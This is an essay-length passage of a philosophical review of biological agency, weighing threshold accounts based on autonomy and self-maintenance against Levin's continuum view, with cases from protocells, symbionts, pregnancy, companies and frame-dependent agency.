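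Stapleton and Froese apply the conditions to groups of animals. Simulated birds can flock realistically if each follows three rules: avoid collisions, match its neighbours' velocity and stay near the centre. Stapleton and Froese allow that a flock may be an individual and that it largely moves itself, but they deny that it has norms. There is a flock if the birds follow the rules and none if they don't. A flock cannot do better or worse at surviving, so it has nothing to regulate. The argument works for the simulation but is less secure for real birds, which may adjust how they fly together when a hawk appears.

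An ant colony is a stronger candidate for an agent composed of agents. The ants cannot survive alone, chemical markers determine which ants belong, workers keep the colony's food and temperature within limits, and soldiers die to protect the colony. Stapleton and Froese consider these colonies perhaps the clearest example, though they note that a colony moves only when each ant walks to the new site. A human body is more tightly integrated, but its cells may be too constrained to count as agents themselves.

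A company is an even harder group to exclude. Its sales pay wages, the wages keep people working, and their work produces the goods it sells. If cash runs low, the company can raise prices or cut costs before it becomes insolvent, which resembles adaptivity. Stapleton and Froese think institutions might meet the conditions, and Tomczyk concludes that some groups do.

Tomczyk also reports John Mingers's objection to applying autopoiesis to societies. A cell makes its own components, but a company does not make its employees, who can leave or belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this problem by treating communications, not people, as the components of a social system. Mingers replied that Luhmann never adequately explained how communications arise from interactions between people.

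Mingers's objection counts against calling a company autopoietic, but not against calling it an agent under the 2009 definition, which requires processes to sustain one another but doesn't require them to manufacture their parts. The processes could be activities such as buying, selling and paying wages, which would stop without the rest of the business even though the employees would live on. Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno can still exclude the company because it has no metabolism of its own, and Rosslenbroich and colleagues can exclude it because it is not alive.

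Admitting companies is not obviously an error. Courts and newspapers treat them as acting, and Barandiaran and colleagues thought the concept of agency was open enough to cover collective organisations. A company also doesn't need a mind to be a minimal agent. Stapleton and Froese doubt that groups have a first-person perspective even when they act as a unit.

Tomczyk's case for human-machine systems is weaker. She argues that a person and a smartphone that continually affect each other during a task form a single agent. She concedes that only the human part sets the system's boundary and provides its goals, but thinks this does not matter. It does matter if mutual dependence determines what belongs to an individual, because the person and the phone can each persist without the other. If close interaction during a task were enough, a woman and her pencil would become a new agent whenever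 she did a sum, and the individuality condition would exclude very little.

### Actions that do not serve survival

A threshold strict enough to exclude flames may also exclude behaviour that is plainly action. Pacific salmon swim upriver to spawn and then die. A soldier may throw himself on a grenade to save his friends, which guarantees his own death, and a retired teacher may spend the afternoon playing chess. Tomczyk's examples are writing a book and voting in an election. None of these actions has to help the actor survive.

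The 2009 definition can exclude even an attempt to feed. To test whether chemotaxis depends on metabolism, researchers have checked whether mutant bacteria that cannot metabolise a chemical still swim towards it. A mutant that does so gains nothing. The definition requires that a change in coupling contribute to the system's maintenance, so this swimming would not count as an action at all, even a failed one. Yet under the normativity condition, actions can fail. Egbert's formula is better because it requires only that self-preserving behaviour *tend* to prolong the system's existence. That covers a hunt that happens to fail, but not the salmon's spawning, which reliably kills them.

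Autonomy theorists can reply that self-maintenance explains how there came to be individuals with goals, but that those goals need not all serve self-maintenance. On this view, the chess player is an agent because she is a living, self-maintaining being, and she acts when she tries to win. This fits the examples well, but it no longer explains what makes a norm the agent's own. The theorist can still exclude a thermostat on grounds of individuality, but now needs a new way to distinguish a chess move from a Parkinson's tremor, because neither maintains the person. An obvious way is to say that she intends the move, but intentions belong to the standard conception of action, and a bacterium has none.

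The other reply, which underlies the idea of sensorimotor autonomy, is to trace every purpose back to maintaining something, though not necessarily the actor's body. Spawning maintains a lineage, a soldier ant's death maintains its colony, and playing chess maintains a network of habits. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this when they write that a threat need not be direct. An agent may respond to a tension or imbalance and so avert a more serious danger later.

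This reply keeps norms tied to self-maintenance but makes the account hard to test. Almost any behaviour sustains some system, so a theorist who may choose the system afterwards can nearly always find one that fits. The reply also tends to change which system counts as the agent. If the ant's death serves the colony's norms, the account implies that the colony is the agent, and it becomes unclear whether the ant did anything. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for adopted norms, but only where success or failure affects the individual, and a dead soldier cannot benefit from his success. The reply is also hard to apply to someone who plays a single game of chess to please a nephew and never plays again, since her moves sustain no habit of playing.

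Stapleton and Froese suggest a partial solution, arguing that a system can be an agent without meeting the conditions at every moment. For example, a lizard playing dead lets a cat push it around before running off, and people can temporarily put social norms before their own needs. This argument preserves the chess player's status as an agent, but it does not explain why her moves are actions. It also requires changing the 2009 definition, under which a system counts as an agent in a particular interaction.

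Detaching purpose from survival seems the less damaging choice, because it leaves a clear test for which systems can be agents. But then self-maintenance cannot by itself explain what an action is.

### The same cases under Levin's test

Levin guards against overattribution by asking which way to predict and control a system works best for the effort it takes. The kind of answer differs from case to case.

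| Case | Threshold accounts | An efficient way to change what it does |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Not an agent | Turn the dial |
| Candle flame | Excluded by adaptivity and by closure | Trim the wick or restrict the air |
| Hurricane | Excluded by adaptivity and by closure | None is practical, though physics helps to predict its path |
| Oil droplet | The 2007 droplet is excluded, but a refuelling one is disputed | Set up a chemical gradient |
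| Ecosystem | Excluded if it does not govern its exchange or has no norms of its own | Add or remove species, water or nutrients |
| Company | Admitted by some accounts unless they require life or metabolism | Make an offer or an argument |

On both approaches, a flame is nothing like a person. They differ most over the thermostat and the company. The thermostat ranks above the clock on Levin's test, but has no agency on any threshold account. The company would rank close to humans on Levin's test, since a good argument can change its plans. A critic could object that the argument persuades the directors and not the company, but Levin's test measures only whether the argument works.

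Salmon, soldiers and chess players are not a problem for Levin's test, because it does not depend on survival. We can predict a chess player's moves by assuming that she wants to win, and change them by showing her a better move.

Levin's test also avoids overattributing agency to the cardboard triangles. A viewer who sees the large triangle as a bully may correctly expect it to chase the others, so if successful prediction were enough, the triangle might qualify as an agent. But Levin's test is based on control, and it groups the triangle with the clock because nobody can change the ending by calming the triangle down or bargaining with it. They have to move the cardboard and photograph it again.

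## Whether a threshold can avoid being arbitrary

Threshold theorists can exclude a thermostat without much trouble, but an oil droplet that picks up fuel is a borderline case for them, and chemists will probably make many more systems like it. Continuum theorists take such cases as a sign that every threshold is arbitrary. Their argument has three steps:

1. A series of systems leads from a clear non-agent, such as salt water, to a bacterium, and each system differs only slightly from the next.
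2. A slight difference cannot turn a non-agent into an agent.
3. So no point in the series divides non-agents from agents, and anyone who draws a line there is expressing a preference.

Evolution and embryonic development both provide series of this kind. *TAMING of the abrupt emergence* (2026) uses Levin's work to reconstruct a similar argument that consciousness emerges gradually.

The second step is the weak one, because slight differences add up. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne illustrate this with flight. Birds gradually evolved the ability to fly, but it would be absurd to say that their wingless ancestors could already fly to a lesser degree. A trait can therefore evolve gradually without having been there all along. The example doesn't show exactly when flight began, or whether that question has an answer.

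"Arbitrary" can mean several things. A boundary may be vague, so that some cases fall on neither side. It may be conventional, so that people could have put it elsewhere without making a mistake. Or it may explain nothing. The voting age is precise but conventional. The boundary between day and night is vague, but it depends on the position of the sun, not a decision. Whether a bacterium contains an even number of atoms is precise and not up to us, but it explains nothing about the bacterium.

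### Vague boundaries

Any exact time for the start of night would be arbitrary, but it would only affect how we classify dusk. No sensible definition makes noon part of the night. Similarly, a threshold theorist can accept that there is no answer to whether some chemical systems are agents, and still hold that a thermostat is definitely not one.

Biologists already work with blurred boundaries. Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, notes that multicellularity has a fairly clear definition even though some organisms are multicellular only part of the time. In *The challenging biology of transients*, Etxeberria and Ruiz-Mirazo (2009) call systems somewhere between the inert and the living "transients". They consider making and studying these systems an important scientific goal, although it makes life harder to define.

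Accepting a blurred edge is a problem for autonomy theorists who hold that a system either has closure of constraints or lacks it. A vesicle (a tiny bubble enclosed by a membrane) that made half of its membrane molecules and picked up the rest from the water would seem to maintain its membrane only partly. A theorist who accepts this description gives up the claim that closure is all or nothing, at least for the simplest systems.

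The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell rejects fixed criteria for agency. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), he objects to definitions that make agency all or nothing, although he also thinks every living organism can act. His objection counts against a sharp threshold but is compatible with one that has borderline cases.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) makes a more serious criticism. It notes that researchers have no agreed threshold at which a self-organising system becomes an agent, and that the autonomy tradition treats agency as appearing once matter crosses a fuzzy biological boundary. This approach risks "descriptive vitalism", in which theorists label the difference between living and non-living things without explaining how agency could have emerged gradually from simpler matter. The fuzziness of the boundary would be harmless on its own.

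### How a gradual change can produce a switch

A simple model shows how a difference in kind can come from a gradual change. Suppose that two chemical processes sustain each other. Let x and y be their amounts, k the rate at which each sustains the other, and d the rate at which each decays:

dx/dt = k·y − d·x

dy/dt = k·x − d·y

If d = 1 and the two amounts start out equal, they stay equal, and the solution is

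x(t) = x(0)·e^((k − 1)t)

Each process halves in about 0.7 time units with no help from the other (k = 0). At k = 0.9 the pair still runs down, but takes about 7 time units to halve. At k = 1.1 it doubles about every 7 time units until something limits it, such as a shortage of raw material.

The outcome changes in kind at k = d. When k is less than d, the pair dwindles away whatever amounts it starts with, and when k is greater than d, the pair lasts. Nobody chose this threshold. If we measured time in hours instead of minutes, k and d would change in the same proportion, so the switch would still come where they are equal. A rule that a system must last ten minutes, by contrast, would be a convention.

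However, very little happens close to the switch:

| k | What the pair does | Amount after 10 time units, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Halves in 6.9 time units | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | Halves in 69 time units | 0.90 |
| 1 | Stays the same | 1 |
| 1.01 | Doubles in 69 time units | 1.11 |
| 1.1 | Doubles in 6.9 time units | 2.72 |

The halving time grows smoothly and without limit as k approaches 1. At k = 0.999 it is about 700 time units, so someone who watched for only ten units could hardly distinguish that pair from one with k = 1.001.

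The amount that finally survives is no more abrupt. Suppose the raw material supports at most an amount K, and the sustaining rate falls to k(1 − x/K) as the pair uses it up. Growth stops when this rate equals d, which gives

x = K(1 − d/k)

This is 9% of K at k = 1.1, 1% at k = 1.01 and zero at k = 1. Other rules do produce a jump. If a process gives little help until it is abundant, so that kx²/(1 + x²) replaces kx in the equations, two processes present in equal amounts always die out when k is below 2. Just above 2, they can each settle at an amount close to 1 if they start with enough.

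A threshold theorist may conclude that the boundary between systems that sustain themselves and those that do not can be a natural fact, even when the underlying quantity varies smoothly. A continuum theorist may reply that two systems on either side of the boundary can be almost identical, and that it would be strange if only one of them had something as important as agency.

The model does not show where agency begins. Epidemics and nuclear chain reactions have the same kind of threshold. An epidemic, for example, grows only if each case causes more than one new case on average. The model includes mutual dependence and precariousness, but the pair has no boundary of its own and does nothing to change its exchange with its surroundings. The model shows that nature contains thresholds, but a threshold theorist still has to show that agency begins at one of them.

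### From loose reactions to swimming cells

Research on the origin of life can fill in the series with plausible chemistry. In *On the way towards ‘basic autonomous agents’*, Ruiz-Mirazo and Mavelli (2008) simulated protocells made from fatty molecules and short chains of amino acids. They asked whether anything simpler than a swimming bacterium, such as a cell with no proteins, RNA or DNA, could be a minimal agent.

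The table starts with reactions in open water and ends with a cell that swims.

| System | What is new | Who begins to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Loose reactions in water | The network may speed up its own production | No threshold theorist |
| Reactions in a vesicle | A membrane encloses them, but its molecules come from outside | No threshold theorist |
| A vesicle that makes its own membrane | The reactions produce what encloses them | Weber and Varela, who already find purpose in self-production |
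| A vesicle with a steady ion pump | The cell spends energy to control what crosses its membrane | Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno, and Moreno and Mossio for their minimal agent if the cell also maintains the pump |
| A vesicle whose pump responds to swelling | The cell corrects a drift before it bursts | Di Paolo, Moreno and Mossio for their adaptive agent, and probably Barandiaran and colleagues |
| A cell that moves towards food | The cell changes its surroundings by changing its position | Anyone who requires movement |

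Rosslenbroich and colleagues would draw the line wherever life begins, and where that is in the series is itself disputed.

Ruiz-Mirazo and Mavelli exclude loose reactions for two reasons. Without a membrane, it is practically impossible for a chemical system to separate inside from outside, so nothing can count as an action's source or beneficiary. The membrane also has to belong to the system, because the system can only regulate its exchanges if it can alter the membrane from within. They don't count a vesicle as an agent just because it makes its own membrane, since it may have no active control over the matter and energy that flow through it. They define an agent as a system that actively changes its boundary conditions in a way that helps maintain the system. A system can do this with an ion pump, which can also store energy for other reactions by maintaining a gradient.

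Ruiz-Mirazo and Mavelli's cell simulation includes a limit that nobody has to choose. Water flows in or out until the total concentration is the same on both sides of the membrane. If the contents grow too large for the membrane to enclose even as a sphere, the cell bursts. If it has enough membrane for two equal spheres of half the volume, it divides. A single cell therefore lasts only while its membrane has between 1 and about 1.26 times the area of a sphere with the same volume. Ruiz-Mirazo and Mavelli admit that dividing every cell into equal halves is a crude simplification, so the upper limit partly reflects a modelling choice. But the lower limit follows from geometry, because a sphere has the smallest surface area of any shape with the same volume.

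The rows do not have to appear in this order. Hanczyc's oil droplets move along chemical gradients without making a membrane or pumping ions. This is awkward for continuum theorists who think agency is a single quantity, because they would need a way to decide whether a moving droplet has more of it than a stationary cell that maintains itself.

Threshold theorists also have the problem that they start counting agents at different rows. They could all agree on the chemistry, such as whether a given pump responds to swelling, and still disagree about which of several real changes marks the beginning of agency. Water changes abruptly when it freezes and when it boils, but neither change marks the point where it becomes warm. A continuum theorist can say that "agent" is like "warm" and that the breaks in the series have no special connection with agency. Threshold theorists need to show that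 "agent" is more like "liquid", which starts and stops applying at abrupt changes.

The disagreement therefore gives limited support to the charge of convention. It suggests that theorists have some choice over which break to call the start of agency, but not that they could have put the line anywhere, because none of them counts loose reactions or a vesicle assembled from outside as an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues have the best available answer to the charge when they argue that one kind of organisation gives rise to individuality, asymmetry and normativity together. If they are right, the change that brings in all three has a better claim than the others to mark the start of agency. On their account, this change is probably the appearance of the responsive pump, since a pump that always runs at the same rate does not adjust the exchange to the state of the cell.

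### Does the concept explain anything?

DiFrisco and Gawne raise the remaining objection, that agency explains nothing. They call biological agency a concept without a research programme. They mainly criticize the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh, whom they interpret as claiming that mechanisms and natural selection cannot explain what organisms do. Sultan says in Quanta Magazine that DiFrisco and Gawne misunderstood the proposal, which concerns physical processes and involves no conscious desire.

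DiFrisco and Gawne divide goal-directedness into two kinds. The first is adaptation. Natural selection explains why it exists, and feedback mechanisms shaped by selection explain how it works in each organism. The second requires representing goals in a mind, which they think only humans and perhaps a few other animals can do. They think yeast, ferns and mammals share no other kind of goal-directedness for biological agency to explain.

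DiFrisco and Gawne also doubt that anyone could identify an organism's goals without appealing to selection or asking the organism. If a stem cell dies instead of becoming a specialised cell, was death its goal? Animals tend towards death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, a pattern that Babcock and McShea treat as a sign of goal-directedness. Survival is also an unreliable guide to an organism's goals. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season. DiFrisco and Gawne say that biologists have to count the offspring to find out whether this behaviour is adaptive.

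Their example of an empty explanation is that a wound heals because the organism is an agent with the goal of healing. This explanation does not let us predict when healing will go wrong and contribute to a tumour. Biologists might be able to predict this by studying the signals between cells.

These arguments weaken threshold accounts less than they weaken the claim that agency can't be explained mechanistically. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that a cell's parts depend on one another and keep it going. They object that the word "agency" is dispensable, because Moreno, Mossio and others can describe this dependence without it. The arguments are a bigger problem for Barandiaran and colleagues, who hold that regulation must come from the agent as a whole. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that no experiment could test claims of this kind, because nobody can alter an organism as a whole without altering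 its parts.

Ball thinks the critique rests on a category error. In his view, agency is a phenomenon for biologists to explain, and was never meant to compete with mechanistic explanations. He compares it to photosynthesis. A chemist could describe light absorption, electron transfers and the splitting of water without using the word "photosynthesis", but nobody concludes that photosynthesis isn't real. Melting is also real, although it consists of molecules overcoming the bonds between them.

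Ball adds that natural selection alone leaves most of an organism's behaviour unexplained. We can infer from it that foxes chase hares and that hares run away, but to predict which way a particular hare will turn, we would need to know about the terrain, the hare's tiredness and how its brain combines such information. He hopes that a theory of agency would show what these decisions have in common across species.

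This is a good reply to the charge that agency is a failed explanation, but it does not show that agency is a single phenomenon. Biologists know which reactions make up photosynthesis and can tell whether a cell carries them out, but they have no comparable test for agency. Ball treats a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, as pursuing its prey much as a fox pursues a hare. Most threshold theorists would exclude the phage, because it has no metabolism and generally drifts until it meets a bacterium. Ball concedes in his later essay for Quanta Magazine that no theory of agency can yet support a research programme.

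Fulda proposes two requirements for making biological agency scientifically respectable, which he calls causal location and explanatory indispensability. Threshold accounts meet the first reasonably well, because they locate agency in a particular organisation of physical processes. Which side of a threshold a system is on also makes a testable difference. If we remove the outside supply of membrane molecules, a vesicle that makes its own may last, while one that cannot will eventually fall apart. If we disable the pump in a cell that depends on it, the cell may burst and be unable to make more pumps.

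DiFrisco and Gawne could accept all of this and still ask why the pumping cell should be called an agent. One answer is that talk of goals saves effort. Bourrat and Barron find in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (2026) that goal-based explanations can be shorter and easier to compute than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works. But saving effort is a matter of degree and depends on who is explaining, so this defence fits Levin's continuum better than a threshold.

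The pumping cell also shows a deeper disagreement about where goals come from. Ruiz-Mirazo and Mavelli assume that such cells became agents before they could copy molecular templates, which later made heredity much more reliable. If chemists assembled such a cell from scratch, it would have no history of natural selection. An autonomy theorist could still say that the pump serves the cell, because the cell would burst without it. DiFrisco and Gawne could not cite a selected function, and would presumably say that the cell merely works in a certain way.

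### Different concepts for different purposes

The philosopher Samir Okasha doubts that a single concept of agency could serve every purpose biologists and philosophers have for it. Moss discusses his proposal in *Normativity, Autonomy, and Agency* (2024). Okasha finds two reasons for calling organisms agents. Some people want to say what is distinctive about organisms, while others find that treating an organism *as if* it were an agent helps them work out why its behaviour evolved.

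He then compares four concepts of agency. The least demanding requires only that a thing's behaviour have an internal cause, as when a rat moves its paw itself rather than having an experimenter move it. AI researchers require a system to sense its surroundings and respond flexibly. Economists require choices consistent enough to look like an attempt to maximise something. Philosophers of action usually require beliefs, desires and intentions.

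Okasha recommends the economists' or the philosophers' concept for treating organisms as if they were agents. A biologist can ask what a bird would do if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, without supposing that it has that plan. He thinks the AI concept comes closest to describing what is distinctive about organisms. But it also covers thermostats, and he concludes that none of the four concepts captures the autonomy that seems to set organisms apart.

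On this view, a threshold can suit one purpose and be useless for another. An ecologist who studies how birds choose mates may need to know whether their choices are consistent, but not whether the birds' constraints are closed. Someone who studies how people treat chatbots may need a different concept. Our interests guide which concept we choose, but the facts then largely determine which systems fall under it.

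Moss sees a risk of circularity in Okasha's first project. If we define agency as whatever is distinctive of organisms, we cannot then claim to have discovered that only organisms are agents. This criticism applies most to Rosslenbroich and colleagues, who tie agency to life from the start. It applies less to Barandiaran and colleagues, who begin with the ordinary idea of doing something and leave room for agents that are not alive.

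But they would not be satisfied with one useful concept among several, because they claim to describe genuine agents, whose norms would exist regardless of what anyone wanted to explain. Moss asks whether norms could begin with the living cell, or whether a consistent naturalist must look for their origins in non-living matter.

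## Whether individuality and norms belong to the system or to its observer

If Barandiaran and colleagues are right, cells had boundaries and norms of their own long before biologists described them. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first making choices that the system itself does not determine. Most of them work at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take.

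Drawing on Barandiaran's group and on Moreno, Abel and colleagues divide agency into four properties: having a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having goals, and adapting one's behaviour to reach them. For each property, an observer has to decide something in advance, such as where the boundary runs or which goals count as meaningful. Abel and colleagues call these choices together a reference frame, and hold that agency is always relative to one.

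Agency could depend on a frame of reference without being a matter of opinion. A passenger walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and anyone can measure both. The threat to threshold accounts comes from the further claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Abel's group support this claim with examples and earlier results, but acknowledge that they have neither a formal proof nor an exact definition of a frame.

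### Four properties and four choices

The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what she is doing, we might count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings. With software, there are even more places to draw the boundary. If a learning program uses a neural network to process what it observes, we could include the whole network in the "agent" or only the last few layers, and the agent's best strategy can change with that choice.

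Threshold theorists accept that an observer can draw boundaries anywhere, but they claim that mutual dependence singles one out. The woman's metabolism and the stick would each persist without the other, so the stick lies outside her. Neither boundary in the software encloses processes that keep one another going, so a threshold theorist would conclude that the program has no boundary of its own.

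This reply's weak point is that someone has to list the processes before testing which ones depend on which. A biologist studying the chemistry inside a red blood cell treats the cell as a stable structure, while one studying circulation treats it as part of the flow. Montévil and Mossio concede that any actual description of closure is partial. Still, further experiments can show that an incomplete list is wrong about a cell.

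The second property is being the source of an action. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over is not the source of its fall. In 2023, Zachary Kenton and colleagues developed a method for finding agents in a causal model, and noted that the result depends on which variables the model includes. Two plausible sets of variables can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same situation.

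If one set of variables omits a real influence, we can say that its answer is mistaken, and the omission doesn't show that the facts depend on the observer. But this reply fails when two complete descriptions only arrange the same facts differently, as when one modeller treats a membrane's permeability as a parameter and another treats it as a variable. Of the three conditions in the 2009 definition, asymmetry is the most vulnerable to the argument from frames.

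Too many possible goals fit a system's behaviour. An observer can say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from a system's behaviour what rewards it is pursuing, faces a mathematical version of this problem. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because all actions are then equally good. To get a useful answer, researchers have to add a principle, such as a preference for simpler explanations.

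This result concerns what we can infer from inputs and outputs, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues look inside the system. They would find nothing in the rock or the thermostat that keeps either in existence. The result is therefore a greater problem for views that identify goals from behaviour than for theirs. But Abel and colleagues can still ask why self-maintenance should be the goal that counts.

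Whether a system is adaptive also depends on which changes we count. A program that always gives the same output for the same input adapts if any change of output counts, but not if the rule linking inputs to outputs must change. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh concluded in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what that something is. For Di Paolo, the relevant changes are those that correct a drift towards the limit of viability. This criterion is only as objective as the claim that the limit sets a standard for the system.

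### Ascribed and genuine autonomy

Some enactivists had already conceded part of this. *Ascriptional and 'genuine' autonomy* distinguishes the autonomy someone ascribes to a system from the autonomy the system really has, then argues that the distinction cannot hold in its strict sense because every description is made by an observer.

Rohde and Stewart explain the difficulty with a story from Maturana and Varela about a submarine pilot who has never left his vessel. He steers through a reef by reading meters and pulling levers. Someone on the shore sees him avoiding obstacles, but the pilot has no idea what a reef is. A biologist watching a bacterium is like the person on the shore, and can describe it only in human concepts.

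This leaves Rohde and Stewart's fortified ascription, a judgement of agency backed by a testable hypothesis about mechanism. Such a judgement claims less than the discovery of a genuine agent would, but perhaps not much less. Geologists' accounts of continental drift are also observers' descriptions and open to revision, but they describe movement that was happening before there were geologists.

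Cummins doubts that appealing to mechanisms can settle whether individuality and norms belong to the system or to its observer. He thinks such appeals "may serve to convince friends, but will hardly convert sceptics", since an exact procedure may still fail to match what it is supposed to explain. He adds that cognitive psychologists once made elaborate models of the mind look objective by showing that a simple machine could carry them out.

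That is a fair warning about models, but experiments on real cells can show whether a cell maintains itself. They don't show that maintaining itself is a norm for the cell, and Cummins separates autonomy from agency on this point. He thinks we can judge autonomy disinterestedly, although the verdict may vary with the time scale and the level of detail, whereas calling something an agent means taking its side and expressing some empathy with it. He also points out that Maturana and Varela once called living things "purposeless systems", a view that Varela later abandoned.

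### Pregnancy and symbionts

The boundary of an individual is harder to draw when organisms live inside or on one another than when an organism uses a stick. Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher (2020) use enactive concepts in *Pregnant Agencies* but find the individuality condition problematic in pregnancy. There is no agreement on when an embryo becomes a biological individual, and on one view it becomes one only after its organs have formed.

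Philosophers also disagree about whether a foetus is part of its mother. On the container view, it is inside her body but not part of it. Elselijn Kingma argues that it is part of her, because her body integrates it metabolically and both help to maintain the pregnancy.

The test of mutual dependence has conflicting results for pregnancy. The foetus depends on its mother's metabolism, but her metabolism would continue without the foetus, which suggests that the foetus is not part of her. But if Kingma is right that both help to maintain the pregnancy, the processes that sustain it run through both bodies and arguably form a network of their own. The test would then distinguish a foetus, a mother and a pregnancy, with no sharp division between them.

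Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher propose replacing individuality with individuation, a concept from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon. Individuation is the continuing process by which a living thing builds itself out of its surroundings while keeping itself distinct from them. In their view, a 32-cell embryo whose cells could each still become any type of cell is not yet an individual but is already individuating. They describe pregnancy as "not one, not two" and regard both mother and foetus as agents who take part in it.

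The boundary is unclear because the two bodies are entangled, but the observer still does not decide where it lies, and a biologist who declared it sharp would be wrong. The 2009 definition, however, requires a system that has already distinguished itself, so it is hard to apply to one that is still doing so.

Symbionts, organisms that live in close association with a host, pose a different problem. Militello discusses *Mixotricha paradoxa*, a single-celled organism. Bacteria on its surface, rather than its own four flagella, propel it by beating in coordination. When researchers removed or inhibited the bacteria with antibiotics, it could no longer move.

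The host cell and its bacteria swim if we treat them as one system, but if we consider the host alone, the bacteria carry it. The host seems unable to live without the bacteria, which gives the larger unit a good claim to be an individual, but each bacterium also has its own metabolism and membrane.

Bacteria that form a biofilm can belong to a collective for only part of their lives. They swim to a surface and attach to it, and once there are enough of them, they stop swimming and build a shared matrix. When the matrix breaks up, they switch their genes for swimming back on.

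Cummins is therefore right that the framing determines which agent we talk about, but it doesn't follow that the framing creates the agent. Barandiaran and colleagues define a system as an agent for a particular coupling, and they expect autonomous systems to overlap and nest. Whether the host cell is doing the swimming and whether the larger unit is doing it are then separate questions, and the observer doesn't determine the answer to either.

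### Individuality as prediction

Such cases would be easier to settle if we could find individuals without knowing in advance what they look like. In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) propose that an individual is a collection of things that carries information from its own past into its future. They imagine visitors to another planet who have to pick out living individuals from measurements alone, and who cannot rely on membranes or genes because these may be peculiar to life on Earth.

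Let S be the present state of a candidate system, E the present state of its environment and S′ the system's next state. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much one quantity tells us about another. A vertical bar means "given that we already know". The theory uses three measures:

organismal individuality = I(S′; S)

colonial individuality = I(S′; S | E)

environmental determination = I(S′; E | S)

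The first measures how well the system's present predicts its future. The second measures how much the system's present improves that prediction for someone who already knows the environment, and the third measures how much the environment improves it for someone who already knows the system.

A system with two possible states, A and B, shows how these differ. In this example, the system and its environment are each equally likely to be in either state.

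| How the system gets its next state | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| It repeats its own present state | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| It copies an environment that changes at random | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| It stays the same if a random environment is in state A and switches if it is in B | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| It has already copied an environment that never changes | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

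In the third row, neither the system nor the environment alone predicts anything about the next state, but together they predict it perfectly. Krakauer and colleagues think many microbes are closer to this case, because they persist through constant interaction with their surroundings. The fourth row shows how a system can internalise a stable environment, so that its own state becomes a good predictor of its future.

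These measures come in degrees and allow individuals inside other individuals. In a recent example, *Community First Theory* reports on cells of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism, that divide to form communities of eight. In the early phase, 97% of the cells were strongly coupled to their siblings. By the middle phase, 27% had become effectively self-determined while remaining in the group, and some of the coupling returned before the next division. On this measure, a cell's individuality can rise and fall within one round of growth.

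The observer still has to choose the variables, the time scale and where the system ends. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, so ten variables allow 1,022 divisions. Ranking these divisions by prediction does not determine where to stop enlarging the system, because organismal and colonial individuality never fall as it grows. Krakauer's group concede that a precise boundary requires an added penalty for size.

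*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies a stricter rule to simulated ecosystems. A group counts as an individual only if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and if adding anything would make the prediction worse. Groups of species can meet both conditions. The rule sets a boundary, but somebody again had to choose the rule.

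For a threshold theorist, the larger problem is that a system can be predictable without maintaining itself. A stone carries a carved name into the future extremely well but does nothing to preserve it. Krakauer and colleagues see the need for something more, and look to error-correcting mechanisms to distinguish living things from merely physical ones. Their measure can show how strongly a boundary stands out, but it can't replace an account of what the system does to maintain that boundary.

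### From survival to norms

Suppose that biologists agreed on a cell's boundary. They would still need a reason to say that the cell can succeed or fail. Threshold accounts take that reason from survival, in an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The cell lasts only if it replaces its membrane fast enough.
2. So if the cell is to last, it has to replace its membrane fast enough.
3. So the cell ought to replace its membrane fast enough.

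The second line only restates the first. The third adds the assumption that the cell should last, or at least that lasting is its goal. A snowman also lasts only if it stays below freezing, but nobody concludes from this that it ought to stay cold.

A snowman does nothing to keep itself cold, so requiring activity would exclude it, but activity alone isn't enough either. The philosopher Justin Garson imagines a gas leak in a laboratory that knocks out every scientist who tries to seal it, and so keeps itself going. He also mentions panic disorder, in which each attack makes the sufferer more nervous and further attacks more likely. If something had a function whenever it helped itself persist, a panic attack would be working properly when it brought on the next one.

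Autonomy theorists can exclude both cases. The leaking gas does not make or repair the pipe, so the leak lacks closure. Panic attacks belong to a person, and we should judge them by their effect on her whole organisation, not by whether they perpetuate themselves. These replies identify which systems have norms, but they don't explain why a system with closure ought to do what it has to do to last.

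The argument is easier to defend if it claims only what agency requires, which is a standard of success that comes from the system's own organisation, not a duty. We could judge a cell's ion pump by many standards, including how quickly it would make the cell burst. Survival stands out because the pump would not exist if cells organised in this way did not last, whatever anyone prefers. This gives the cell a standard that a thermostat lacks, but it doesn't establish Jonas's view that the cell cares about meeting it.

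Another defence treats closure as a template for building models instead of a definition. Maël Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto have used it this way to study how breast tissue takes shape. They grew cells in a three-dimensional gel and modelled the constraints on them, which experimenters can vary more widely than a living body would allow. Models always simplify, so an odd case like the gas leak would no longer be a refutation. But people choose models for their own purposes, and a threshold that belonged only to a useful model would not be a discovery about the cell.

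### Fulda's dilemma

Fulda thinks that deriving goals from self-maintenance confuses a behavior's effects with its goal. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left when the gazelle jumps left, and would have turned right if the gazelle had gone right. Explaining the turn by a goal means saying that the cheetah does whatever catching the gazelle requires in the circumstances. Hunting also keeps cheetahs alive, but we can't infer from this effect which way this cheetah would have turned.

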